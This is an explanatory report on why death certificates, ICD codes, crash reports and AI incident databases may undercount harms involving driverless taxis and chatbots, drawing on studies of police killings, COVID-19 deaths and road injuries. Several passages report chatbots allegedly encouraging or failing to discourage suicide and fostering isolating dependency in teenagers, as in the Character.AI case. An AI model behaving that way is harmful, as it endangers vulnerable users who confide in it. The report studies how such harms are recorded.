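# Why official records may undercount harms caused by autonomous AI systems

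## How a harm becomes an official record

Governments count deaths and injuries using routine records such as death certificates, police crash reports, hospital charts and the reports companies file with regulators. Most of these forms predate AI systems that drive cars or hold long conversations with people in distress. A record can therefore be filled in correctly and still not show that an AI system played a part. Some researchers conclude that official figures undercount AI harms. Others think the existing counts are adequate or too high, and others would rather measure rates of harm than count cases. No study has yet directly measured the undercount of AI deaths, so much of the dispute is about how the records work.

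Autonomous AI systems act, or steer what a person does, without a human approving each step. This section uses two hypothetical deaths to trace what happens to the harm such systems may cause. In the first, a driverless taxi hits a man crossing a city street at night, and he dies in hospital the next day. Nobody sat at the wheel, and the car was under the control of an automated driving system, software that does the whole driving task while it is on. In the second, a woman dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot about wanting to die. She controlled her own actions, and the chatbot's part, if any, was what it wrote to her.

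Both have real counterparts. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a pedestrian died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car struck him and he then hit a driverless Waymo taxi in the opposite lane. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of news stories from 2024 to 2026 about suicides, often of teenagers, among people who had confided in chatbots, in many cases over thousands of messages. Plaintiffs in the resulting lawsuits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards.

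### The death certificate

A physician, coroner or medical examiner, known as the certifier, states the cause of death on a form that most countries base on a World Health Organization (WHO) model. In the main part of the form, the certifier writes the condition that directly killed the person on the top line, the cause of that condition on the next line, and so on down to the event that started the sequence. For a man hit by a car, the lines might read "swelling of the brain, due to a fractured skull, due to a collision with a car." A separate part lists conditions that contributed to the death but were not in the sequence, such as heart disease that made him less likely to survive.

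For an injury death, the certifier also picks a manner of death, which in the United States means natural, accident, suicide, homicide, undetermined or pending, and writes a line or two on how the injury happened. That description is the one place where a word like "driverless" or "chatbot" might naturally appear, but the standard form has no specific field for such information. A medical examiner who knows that the car had no driver may mention it or may just write "pedestrian struck by car", and both entries are correct.

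Coders, or software that applies the same rules, then translate the words into International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes. They choose one code as the underlying cause of death: the disease or event that began the chain. Most mortality statistics use only that code. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* divides the choice into numbered steps. In steps SP1 to SP8, the coder finds a starting point. If the certificate gives a single cause, the coder takes it. If it gives several lines, the coder looks at the first condition on the lowest line in use and checks whether it could have caused everything above it. If not, the coder turns to the sequence mentioned first. Later steps deal with obvious causes, ill-defined conditions and conditions unlikely to cause death. In steps M1 to M4, the coder checks whether a special instruction or a more specific term should change the result. When someone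 dies of an injury, the underlying cause is the accident or act of violence rather than the wound, so the underlying cause of the man's death is the collision.

The woman's certificate goes through the same steps, but WHO has a special instruction for suicides that a certifier reports as due to something else. Her certifier might write that the suicide was due to depression or, conceivably, to encouragement from a chatbot. Under the long-standing ICD-10 rule, the coder rejects such a sequence and keeps the suicide as the starting point. The underlying cause therefore leaves out whatever drove the person to suicide, whether it was illness, debt or encouragement from a chatbot. Certifiers also make mistakes, at rates that researchers have measured, but this example assumes that nobody made any in these two deaths.

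### What the codes can express

The United States has coded deaths with ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, since 1999, according to *Proposed Framework for Presenting Injury Data* (Annest, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2014). American hospitals and clinics use a larger national version, ICD-10-CM. In both, an external cause code records how an injury or poisoning happened. Statisticians sort these codes by mechanism (a fall, a firearm, a motor vehicle) and by intent (unintentional, self-harm, assault, legal intervention or war, undetermined), but neither category covers whether a machine was making the decisions.

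The man's death becomes V03.1, a pedestrian injured in a traffic collision with a car, pick-up truck or van. The British health service's online copy of the ICD-10 tables, NHS's *Chapter XX*, shows that the code depends little on who or what was driving. The transport codes start from the victim's own mode of transport and then add what the victim collided with. The table defines a driver as an occupant who operates the vehicle or intends to, so a driverless taxi has no driver in ICD-10 terms. This makes no difference to V03.1, which needs only a pedestrian and a car. If a vehicle goes out of control and then collides with something, the coder records a collision, whether the cause was a burst tyre, a driver who fell asleep, excessive speed or the failure of a mechanical part. Coders would presumably treat a software error the same way.

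The woman's death falls within X60 to X84, the codes for intentional self-harm. These codes, many of which appear in OpenCodelists' *self harm*, differ by method. Official suicide figures add up the deaths in that range. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, for example, counts X60 to X84 plus Y87.0, which covers deaths from the later effects of self-harm (*Codes and classifications*). None of the codes records what the person had read or heard beforehand.

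ICD-10's codes for faulty machines, Y70 to Y82, cover only medical devices that break down or malfunction. The NHS table also excludes any incident that belongs under the transport or self-harm codes, so neither death could qualify.

ICD-10-CM is far more detailed. *FY2027 ICD-10-CM* (2026), from the medical-coding company HCC Buddy, lists 74,879 billable codes in the current edition. A coder can add one to show that someone was using a mobile phone or other electronic equipment at the time of a transport accident, according to a note in Skyscape's *Transport accidents (V00-V99)*. There are also codes for collisions with people riding electric scooters, but none for an automated driving system or a chatbot. The current edition, which took effect on October 1, 2026, added 238 entries, and none are in the external causes chapter, according to HCC Buddy's full list.

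Getting a new code is not especially hard, but someone has to propose it. CDC's *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee Meeting* (2025) lists the proposals US officials heard that September, including items on alkene exposure and burn pits. Many had outside sponsors from hospitals, companies or government agencies. One item, on exposure to blast overpressure, had a presenter linked to the Defense Health Agency, and coders could use the resulting codes thirteen months after the meeting. No item concerned AI. Even a successful proposal would improve only hospital and clinic records, because American death statistics use the original ICD-10, not the US version that these proposals change.

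ICD-11, which came into effect in 2022 and which countries are adopting slowly, is more flexible. A coder begins with a stem code. For the man, this is PA00, an unintentional traffic event injuring a pedestrian, as listed in AutoICD API's *Chapter 23*; for the woman, it comes from the intentional self-harm block. The coder may then add extension codes for detail. Find-A-Code's *Dimensions of external causes*, a commercial site's copy of the 2026 list, has twenty groups of extension codes, including alcohol, drugs, sport, occupation and armed conflict, but none for AI or automation. The transport group has four headings: the victim's mode of transport, the victim's role, the counterpart in the crash, and mechanisms without a counterpart. Under the counterpart heading, Find-A-Code's *XE0JH Car as counterpart in land transport crash* divides cars by body type, with codes for types such as station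 wagons, jeeps and microcars, but has no code for driverless cars.

The nearest match is XE85E, "computer software problem". Find-A-Code's *XE85E Computer software problem* shows that it includes a code for a program or algorithm execution problem. Find-A-Code's *Aspects of incidents related to devices* defines the group containing XE85E by the interaction between patient and device, so the code suits an infusion pump better than a taxi. It would also record a fault, even though the AI system may have worked exactly as its makers intended. Even if a coder attached it to PA00, no standard table would change, because extension codes "should never be used in primary classification coding or tabulation", according to the chapter note in Find-A-Code's *X*.

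So none of the three classifications has a code or extension code for the involvement of an automated or AI system. Both deaths still enter the statistics, one as a road death and the other as a suicide. The totals are right, but nobody can use them to count the deaths that involved AI.

### Crash reports, company reports and incident databases

A police crash report begins with an officer at the scene, who fills in a state form on the people, the vehicles, the road and the apparent causes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, builds its national count of fatal crashes largely from these reports. Some forms now have a field for automation, but the officer has to find out what to put in it. An officer can easily see that a driver's seat is empty, but it is harder to tell whether a car was using partial driving automation, which steers and controls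 speed while a human driver must keep watching the road. Accounts of a single crash can also differ on basic facts such as how many people were hurt. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, an entry in an online catalogue, compares accounts of a Los Angeles crash in July 2026 in which a car hit a pedestrian, crossed the centre line and ran into a Waymo taxi. Waymo reported a seriously injured pedestrian and two riders who alleged injuries. Police told a television station of a critically injured woman and four other people in pain. Another outlet reported the fire department's figure of two people taken to hospital. These accounts may all be true, but anyone counting the injured would get a different total from each.

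Mandatory company reports come from the firm that built or runs the system. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021, since amended, named companies must report certain crashes of vehicles with driving automation. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one such report, from Miami Beach in July 2026. A passenger car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into the front of a Waymo that had already stopped. Waymo stated that its driving system was on and that it was reporting the crash because someone had gone to hospital. The duty to report did not depend on who was at fault. The public version leaves out the street and the exact day. According to Mengesha and colleagues, reporting duties elsewhere are more limited. The European Union's AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems and of the largest general-purpose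 models report serious incidents, but the authorities have no mandate to pool or publish what they receive. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a handful of developers and to catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control, so one woman's suicide would not ordinarily qualify.

An incident database is a public collection of reported AI harms, built mostly from news. The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers who submit articles and editors who review them, and held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses language models to sort clusters of news stories, and held 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to an incident. The totals differ partly because one event can enter AIM more than once. The databases also define incidents differently. The AIID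 accepts an alleged harm in which an AI system is "implicated", while AIM requires that the system's development, use or malfunction led to the harm, directly or indirectly.

### Involvement, attribution and undercount

AI involvement means that an AI system was in use in the events that led to the harm, whether or not it contributed. An AI-attributable harm is one that would not have happened, or would have been less severe, if the AI system had not been used or had behaved properly. The stationary taxi in Miami Beach was involved in the cyclist's injury, but on Waymo's account of the crash, better software probably would not have spared the cyclist much. The Dallas death is less clear. A driverless taxi was certainly involved, but whether the man would otherwise have lived depends on how badly the first car had hurt him and whether the taxi had time to react. The few facts CBS News had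 from the police establish only that the taxi was involved.

An undercount is the difference between the number of harms of a given kind that occurred and the number recorded as that kind. A harm can therefore appear in official records and still be part of an undercount. The death statistics include the man's death as a road death but not as a death involving AI, so it adds only to the undercount of deaths involving AI.

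A record system's sensitivity to a given kind of case is the share of true cases it marks, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unmarked. ICD-coded mortality statistics have no mark for AI involvement, so their sensitivity to it is zero and their specificity is 100%. A system that does have a mark can both miss true cases and mark non-cases. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 deaths involved AI, and that a new checkbox on the death certificate had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.9%. Certifiers would tick it for 60 of the 100 true cases and, wrongly, for about 100 of the other 99,900 deaths. The published figure would be about 160, which is more than half too high, and it would still leave out 40 true cases. When true cases are rare, even a very small rate of false marks can push the total above the true number while many true cases are missed.

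### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a public incident database. The funnel is background to a method for comparing harm with exposure, which is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Mengesha and colleagues give no pass rates for the filters, and nobody has measured them. The right-hand column below assumes, for illustration, that each filter passes 70% of the cases that reach it.

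| Filter | What has to happen | Cases left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone is able to notice it | 700 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 490 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | 343 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 240 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 168 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 118 |

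If each of the six filters passes 70% of the harms that reach it, about 12% get through all six, though no single filter looks severe. The result depends heavily on the pass rate. At 90% per filter, 53% would get through, and at 50%, fewer than 2% would. The 70% is purely illustrative, so the 12% can't be used to estimate the true size of the undercount. Attribution in the table also depends on someone recognizing the AI system's role, so a harm that could be attributed to an AI system may never be.

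The multiplication is valid as long as 70% means the share of cases passing each filter among those that reached it. If it means the share of all harms that would pass each filter on its own, the share reaching the database could be as high as 70%, if every filter stops the same cases, or as low as zero, if they stop different ones, because six losses of 30% add up to more than 100%.

The filters are probably correlated in practice, since a dramatic case is easier to notice, recognise and report. Imagine that half of all harms are conspicuous and pass each filter 95% of the time, while the other half are obscure and pass 45% of the time, so the average is still 70%. Of 1,000 harms, about 368 conspicuous ones and 4 obscure ones reach the database. It then holds 37% of all harms, instead of the 12% it would hold if every harm had a 70% chance at each filter, but 99% of its records come from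 the conspicuous half. Correlation between the filters therefore reduces the undercount but makes the records less representative, and a researcher who knew only the overall share would not notice.

Mengesha and colleagues expect a skew of this sort. They list biases of visibility, media interest, language and incentive to disclose, which they think "compound multiplicatively" along the funnel. One of their examples of a case likely to be included is a fatal autonomous-vehicle crash that a regulator investigates. They consider slow, diffuse harms to people whom journalists seldom write about unlikely to be included, such as those from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few reporters work in English. They also describe harm from conversations about self-harm as often too diffuse, private or personal for anyone to report.

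The death of the man in the street would therefore very likely reach an incident database, even though his death certificate may not mention AI. The woman's death would reach one only if somebody opened her conversations with the chatbot, saw a connection with her death, and took it to a lawyer or a reporter.

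## The case that AI harms are undercounted

A cause of harm tends to drop out of official records when the form has no place for it, when the person filling in the form can't see it, or when naming it would hurt someone's interests. People who think official figures undercount AI harms argue that all three apply to AI. In the hypothetical case of a woman who died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, the death certificate has no field for AI, and the medical examiner may never see the conversations. Her family may not want strangers to read them. The company that runs the chatbot may still have them, but it has to consider the risk of a lawsuit.

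There is no direct measurement of how many AI harms official records miss, so the case for an undercount relies mainly on evidence from other fields, where researchers have compared official counts with a second source and often found large gaps. People who run AI incident databases add some support.

In *Cause of Death?*, law professor Roth (2025) argues that American death certificates often omit relevant information because nobody asked about it. Most people who die get no autopsy, and their certificates record only what a treating physician or funeral director happened to notice. Roth cites a study of 10,000 adolescent suicides reported to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which only 20% of the records addressed the young person's sexuality or gender identity. A certifier may never learn that a teenager was struggling with either, and the certificate has no field for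 it.

HIV is Roth's main example of a cause of death that doctors and relatives had reason to keep off the certificate, because of the stigma for the dead person and the family. It was also easy to miss for medical reasons, since HIV often kills through infections and cancers that a certifier may record instead. Roth cites a study of 132 countries and territories from 1990 to 2018 in which official records attributed about 1.85 million deaths to HIV and AIDS. Correcting for misclassification raised the figure to about 4.17 million, so the records had included roughly 44% of the deaths. The correction comes from a statistical model that doesn't separate deaths misclassified because of stigma from those misclassified by mistake.

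### Police killings

Police killings should be easier to record correctly than HIV deaths, because the cause is usually obvious to everyone present. Unlike deaths caused by AI, they have also had their own category in US death statistics since 1949, now called "legal intervention". It covers injuries that police or other law-enforcing agents inflict while making arrests, keeping order or taking other legal action. The killing need not be unlawful or intentional.

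Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, checked how often the legal intervention code appeared when it should have. They started with the 1,146 deaths in 2015 listed in The Counted, a database that *The Guardian* built from news reports. They removed 60 that did not fit the official definition, such as most pedestrians hit by police cars and people killed by officers in domestic violence. They then sent the remaining 1,086 names to the National Death Index, a federal service that returns the coded causes of death for a named person, and got confirmed matches for 991. A record can carry up to 20 causes, and they accepted a legal intervention code anywhere among them. Only 444 of the 991 records had one.

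Feldman and colleagues used capture-recapture, which works from the overlap between two incomplete lists, to estimate how many deaths both sources had missed. They put the true total for 2015 at 1,166, of which death certificates had identified 44.9% and the newspaper 93.1%. The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make a death more likely to appear on the other, which is doubtful here because reporters and medical examiners both get much of their information from the police. But when the researchers reran the estimate with the strongest dependence found in comparable studies, the total rose only to 1,233 and the certificates' share fell to 42.4%, so the finding that certificates missed more than half of the deaths does not depend on that assumption.

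Suppose a police officer fatally shoots a man, and the certifier writes "gunshot wound of the chest", selects homicide as the manner of death, and describes the injury as "shot by another person". The description is accurate but doesn't mention the police, so the coder assigns a code for assault. If the certifier had written "shot by police officer", the coder would have assigned a code for legal intervention. Feldman and colleagues attribute most of the misclassification to this kind of omission, though coders also make mistakes. Of the 547 matched deaths that lacked the right code, 471 were recorded as assaults. As with the hypothetical man killed by a driverless taxi, the statistics included these deaths but left out the relevant detail.

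The death certificates missed 53% of the fatal police shootings and 86% of the deaths in which police had not used a gun. Of 46 people who died after police used a Taser, only six had the legal intervention code. Coders had classed ten of the others as assaults and ten as accidents. Eight had an undetermined or missing cause, seven had heart or lung disease, and five had a mental or behavioural disorder. A certifier can tell from a bullet wound that somebody fired a gun. But a man whose heart stops during an arrest may also have drugs in his blood and a diseased heart, and the certifier has to decide which of these to record.

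The share of deaths that the certificates missed also varied with local wealth. It was 38% in the richest fifth of counties and 58% to 63% in the other four-fifths. The gap between the richest and poorest counties remained after Feldman and colleagues adjusted for the victim's characteristics, the type of force and the kind of official who certified the death. Among states with at least ten matched deaths, the share missed ranged from 18% in Washington to 100% in Oklahoma. Feldman and colleagues suggest that richer counties may train and fund their investigators better, or may be more open about what their police do, but they tested neither explanation. They found no clear difference between medical examiners and coroners, though they had expected one.

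Feldman and colleagues cite evidence that in large US cities, homicide counts from death certificates track those from police reports almost perfectly. The officials who certify deaths can evidently recognise a killing and classify it correctly when the form has a box for it. But they often leave out who did the killing, which depends on a few words in a free-text field. This matters for AI because a few words in that field are also the only way a chatbot's or a driverless car's involvement would normally be recorded on a death certificate.

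*Mortality Classification for Deaths that Follow the Use of Non-Firearm Force*, a later preprint by Feldman, Lloyd and Solomon (2024), examines cause-of-death statements for 940 deaths from 2012 to 2021 that followed restraint, Tasers or other force without a gun, drawn from cases the Associated Press had collected. The statements mentioned force in 42.6% of cases and drugs in 73.9%. Investigators classed 28.5% of the deaths as homicides. After adjustment, coroners were 19 percentage points less likely than medical examiners to class a death as a homicide. For sheriff-coroners, who may be investigating their own officers, the difference was 17 points. This does not necessarily contradict the 2017 result on certifiers, which concerned mostly shootings and a different outcome.

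Those figures are not an error rate, because the Associated Press included any death that followed force without judging whether the force caused it. Some of these people may have died of drugs. The preprint measures how often investigators mentioned something that was present, which is closer to AI involvement than to AI-attributable harm. It does suggest that when a death has several possible causes, investigators may be more likely to record those that leave clear evidence. A laboratory can find drugs in a blood sample, but being held face down may leave nothing definite for an autopsy to find.

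Roth describes the case of Cayne Miceli, who died in 2009 after staff at a New Orleans jail strapped her to a metal bed. A pathologist saw needle marks on her arms and wrongly attributed her death to drugs before the test results were final. Her father arranged a second autopsy. The needle marks had come from blood draws and intravenous lines, and the tests found no drugs or alcohol. The second pathologist concluded that she had died because she was tied down flat during a severe asthma attack. Most families never get a second autopsy, so an error like this would usually go uncorrected.

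### COVID-19 deaths outside hospital

American death certificates seem to have missed many COVID-19 deaths, even though the disease had a name, a test and worldwide attention. For a 2026 estimate in *Science Advances*, Mathew Kiang, Andrew Stokes and colleagues used about 5.7 million death records of adults aged 25 and over from March 2020 to December 2021, according to Scientific American's *COVID probably killed 150,000 more people in its first two years*. They trained a machine-learning model to recognize the record of a COVID-19 death, using people who had died in hospital, where staff tested most patients. Then they ran the model on the records of people who had died elsewhere and picked out deaths that resembled the hospital COVID-19 cases but listed another cause.

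*Early official COVID death tolls may have undercounted by 19%*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that researchers estimated 995,787 COVID-19 deaths. That is 155,536, or 19%, more than the official count of 840,251 for the period, which includes every death with COVID-19 anywhere on the certificate. The largest gap was among people who died at home. Using a model, they estimated 111,245 additional home deaths from COVID-19, about 16 for every ten that certifiers had attributed to the disease. The certificates for these additional deaths often gave Alzheimer's disease, heart disease or diabetes as the underlying cause. These are all plausible causes of death for an old person, so a certifier with no test result had little reason to look further.

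Boston University's *New Estimates of Uncounted COVID-19 Deaths Reveal Critical Gaps* describes the main assumption behind the estimate, which is that hospital deaths were classified correctly and that the patterns in them also held outside hospital. The first part is fairly safe because hospital testing was nearly universal, but the second is harder to check. The model might not distinguish a COVID-19 death from the death of someone with diabetes who was too frightened to go to hospital in January 2021 and died at home of a heart attack.

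The researchers note that their extra deaths peaked in the same months as the official Covid deaths, and that their total is close to the CDC's estimate of just under a million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. Both points support their estimate, but neither rules out deaths from delayed care, such as that of a diabetic too frightened to seek treatment. Those deaths could also have peaked during the worst waves, and excess deaths include them. The total therefore seems more reliable than the cause assigned to any particular death. The study also did not examine why certifiers missed these cases. Boston University's account mentions too few staff for postmortem testing, uneven training and partisan beliefs, but it takes these explanations from other sources.

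The gap was widest early on. Estimated deaths were 49% above the official count in the worst month of the first wave and 19% above it in the worst month of the second. By then tests were easier to get, and certifiers had presumably got used to the disease. AI chatbots are at a similarly early stage, but no test for their influence is on its way.

### Injuries that never reach the file

A death at least produces a certificate, but an injury can be missing from official records altogether. Researchers can measure how often this happens by linkage, which means matching hospital or registry records to police files, person by person, and counting the patients who appear in only one. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) collects linkage results from several places.

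| Place | Injured people | Share in police records |
|---|---|---|
| Queensland | People hurt in road crashes | About one third |
| France | 59,714 road casualties | 37.7% |
| New Zealand | Vehicle occupants admitted to hospital | Less than two thirds |
| Scotland | Road casualties admitted to hospital | 55% |
| Hong Kong | People who needed hospital care after a crash | 57.5% to 59.9% |
| Hyderabad | Outpatients with non-fatal road injuries | 2.3% |

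In France, researchers had to multiply the national police count of road casualties by 3.4 to correct for those it missed. In Hong Kong, the share of casualties that police recorded fell to about a third for children and cyclists. A cyclist who falls and takes a taxi to hospital has no particular reason to call the police.

A patient without a matching police record may have one under a misspelt name, and Rafe and Das mention a review of 54 linkage studies that found widely varying match rates. The share of injuries that police missed may therefore be somewhat lower than the Queensland figure suggests. The figures also cover different groups of patients. New Zealand's covers people hurt badly enough to stay in hospital, while Hyderabad's covers people who went home the same day, so the table can't be used to rank the police forces. But misspelt names are unlikely to explain a gap this large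 in so many countries.

Rafe and Das studied crashes involving pregnant drivers. No US state crash database has a code for pregnancy, although crashes are the leading cause of traumatic fetal death in the country. An officer can mention a driver's pregnancy only in the written narrative. Rafe and Das ran a text-pattern search over all 5,018,079 police crash narratives in Texas from 2017 to 2025. A language model then read the 6,840 narratives the search flagged, plus about 499,000 of the rest to estimate how many the search had missed. After checking a sample of the model's answers against human readers, they arrived at 5,467 crashes with a documented pregnancy. They then used birth statistics to estimate how many pregnant drivers the crash files should have contained. In the best year, the narratives mentioned 3.09% of that number.

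The strongest predictor of whether an officer mentioned a pregnancy was an injury to the pregnant driver, which raised the odds about 22-fold. But Rafe and Das cite earlier research in which the pregnant woman had no serious injury in 83% of the crashes that killed a fetus. Officers tended to write about pregnancy when somebody was visibly hurt, while much of the harm came from crashes that looked minor.

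This is probably the closest measured parallel to AI involvement in a record that has no field for it. But the 3% figure can't be applied to AI, because most of the unmentioned pregnancies presumably had no bearing on the crash and came to no harm, so leaving them out was sensible. The figure shows how rarely people volunteer a fact that the form does not require, but it doesn't mean that 97% of fetal injuries went unrecorded.

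The same problem affects facts that certainly bear on a crash. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026), another study of Texas narratives, gives examples of factors that officers describe in the text but that the coded fields omit or record inconsistently: a driver had a seizure, fell asleep, skidded on a film of water or lost a wheel. Adding factors from the narratives to the coded fields raised the number of injury and fatal crashes attributed to nine such factors by 10,747 a year. Rafe and Das also conclude from earlier research that coded fields leave out a real factor far more often than they include a false one. Their method recovers only what an officer wrote, so it misses any factor the officer didn't notice.

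Voluntary reporting misses even more. Drug regulators learn about many side effects from doctors and patients who choose to report them. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Doctors have an official reporting form, some training in how to use it, and a prescription chart that names the suspect drug. Someone who wants to report harm from a chatbot to the AI Incident Database has to have heard of it and, in practice, needs a news story or another public document to submit. There is no obvious reason to expect a higher reporting rate for AI harms, but nobody has compared the two.

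### Who and what goes missing

The undercounts in these studies vary between counties, so no single multiplier could correct every county's count, and they tend to affect the same groups of people. Poorer counties missed more police killings than the richest ones. In the poorest fifth of counties, the estimated number of COVID-19 deaths was 34% above the official count. It was 29% above for people who had not finished high school, and 31% above for Hispanic people compared with 15% for white people, as CIDRAP reports. In Alabama it was 67% above. Kiang told Scientific American that the underreporting "wasn't random" and that the areas the pandemic had hit hardest also had the most unrecognised deaths.

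Not all the missing cases come from small or marginal groups. White adults made up about half of the unrecognised COVID-19 deaths because they are such a large group. The share of police killings missed was higher for Black people (61%) than for white people (52%), but the difference was no longer statistically clear after Feldman and colleagues adjusted for place and other factors. Where a person died seems to explain part of the difference. A badly funded coroner's office misses cases among everyone in its county, and some groups are more likely to live in such counties.

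The accuracy of official records also depends on the kind of death. Records are most accurate when the harm happens in front of a professional whose job includes looking for the cause, as in a hospital that tests every patient. They are less accurate when someone dies at home, when the injury leaves no distinctive mark, or when an ordinary disease could explain the death. A chatbot's part in a suicide would meet most of these last conditions. The person is usually alone, the conversation leaves no trace on the body, and a history of depression gives the certifier a complete and reasonable explanation.

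An uneven undercount also distorts comparisons. If Washington's certifiers name the police and Oklahoma's don't, Oklahoma's police look safer than they are. The same could happen to AI products. A product used mostly by well-off adults, whose families read the news and can afford a lawyer, might look more dangerous than one used mostly by poor or isolated people, even if it were safer. This prediction is based on the pattern elsewhere, and no one has tested it on AI products.

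### Harms that never become an event

Incident databases are supposed to catch harms that official statistics leave out, but they have entry conditions of their own. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a source that supports the account and a specific event, with details of what happened, to whom, where and when. The AI system must also pass a "but-for" test, meaning that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. Editors class a harm that nobody has detected yet as an "issue" and keep it separate from incidents. These rules are a sensible way to avoid rumours and duplicates, but they also prevent harms that have no date, or that nobody has noticed, from being recorded as incidents.

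Suppose a teenager spends four hours a night with a companion chatbot for a year, sees less and less of her friends, and starts failing at school. It would be hard to date the incident, and perhaps no single message was objectionable. Her parents may put the changes down to adolescence, perhaps correctly, and the case will not reach a journalist or a hospital.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 incidents from the AIID and a similar repository called AIAAIC. Both repositories define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden. Li and colleagues therefore expect gradual harms, such as psychological addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking through over-reliance on AI, to appear rarely. They chose not to guess at such harms from the incidents they had. They also note that sensational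 and familiar subjects, such as deepfake impersonations, may get more than their share of coverage.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* that incident reports may undercount some harms to children. They coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents, most of them from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Sexualisation was the most common specific harm to an individual child, with 316 cases, many of them involving fake nude images. Addiction or compulsive use had 79 cases, and desensitisation had none, although the codebook included a category for it. Jiao and colleagues warn against reading these counts as a ranking of what hurts children most. They think dependency, subtle persuasion and long-running emotional problems are underreported because such harms build up in private and "rarely generate a discrete reportable event".

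One of their worked examples shows how a slow harm comes to be recorded. A fourteen-year-old boy formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. The dataset records the harm as loss of life. The attachment appears only in the field for what went wrong, under misleading human-like design. If he had become just as attached and unhappy but lived, there would quite possibly have been no lawsuit, no article and no entry. For every death of this kind, there may be many children who were harmed and survived, or very few, and the databases would look the same in either case.

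Neither team measured an undercount. To do that, they would have needed to independently count the children who had become dependent on chatbots and check how many of them were in the databases. They do have a good argument from the definitions. A database that includes only events will miss harms that are not events, however many there are.

Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, also thinks harms are undercounted. Atherton told TIME that worldwide reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms", because journalists cover only some incidents and readers submit only some of the coverage (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Atherton also said that part of the recent rise in recorded incidents reflects greater media interest in AI. An editor can see how haphazardly cases reach the database but is much less able to judge how many never do, so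 this is informed opinion that harms are undercounted, with little indication of by how much.

Even when an incident is recorded, the AI's developer may be unknown. According to Booth, this is true of more than a third of the AIID's incidents since 2023. When a scam with a faked video spreads on Facebook, reporters name Facebook's owner, Meta, but usually can't tell which company's software made the video. Anyone counting the harms linked to a particular video generator would miss these cases, even though they are in the database.

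Companies could fill some of the gaps, but *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains why they mostly don't. McGregor, who founded the AIID, hoped that companies and governments would build a network of shared incident records, but after eight years it has not appeared in the form he wanted. Companies know the most about their own failures, but a frank written account of a harm could be used against them in a lawsuit. Many instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without calling it harm. If McGregor is right, a fair number of the missing cases are already recorded in files that the public can't see.

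### How far the comparison carries

None of the measured gaps is about AI, so concluding from them that AI harms are undercounted is an inference. Its strength depends on the cause of omission and the kind of AI system.

The lack of a place on the form is the problem that carries over most directly to AI. The death certificate has no field for AI, and ICD-10 has no code for it. Certificates missed more than half of police killings even though those had a code, so it is hard to see how they could do better for AI without one. The form is also unlikely to change soon. The US standard certificate dates from 2003, and 26 jurisdictions were still not using it three years after its release, according to Roth. But that revision added questions about pregnancy, tobacco use and the dead person's role in a transport accident, so new questions are possible when enough people want them.

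Whether the certifier can see the cause depends on the system. An officer who arrives at a crash can see that a taxi has no driver, and the operator must report many such crashes to the federal government. A fatal driverless-taxi crash is therefore unlikely to go unnoticed the way COVID-19 did in private homes. Deaths that may involve chatbots are much more like those home deaths. A chatbot's role can be even harder to establish than the virus's, because a swab could have shown whether someone was infected, while two careful readers of a chat history, if anyone obtains it, may still disagree about whether the conversation contributed to the death.

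This also limits what researchers can borrow from the COVID-19 study. Kiang and colleagues trained their model on a large set of hospital deaths with records they could trust, then used it to assess the other deaths. Researchers have no such set for AI, because no hospital or county routinely checks every suicide for chatbot use. A model trained on the cases that reach the news would learn to find more cases like those.

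The pressure against naming a cause of death applies only partly to AI. A sheriff-coroner who investigates a death in the sheriff's own jail has a conflict of interest, but a county coroner who investigates a suicide ordinarily has no reason to protect an AI company. A company facing a lawsuit or a family that wants privacy does have reason to keep quiet. But some families and their lawyers have strong reasons to name the chatbot, and reporters want the story. In the 1980s, few people pushed to have HIV named as a cause of death.

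*The Guardian* found 93% of police killings by reading the news, about twice the share that death certificates identified. AI incident databases are also built mostly from news, so the strongest objection to the analogy with police killings is that these databases may already capture most AI harms. For driverless cars this may well be true. A police killing is sudden, usually happens in public or brings officers to the scene, has a date and a name, and often leads to a police statement. A death under a driverless taxi has nearly all of those features. A suicide after months of private messages has few of them beyond a date and a name, and a year of growing dependence doesn't even have a date. High coverage of police killings is therefore weak evidence of high coverage of harms from chatbots.

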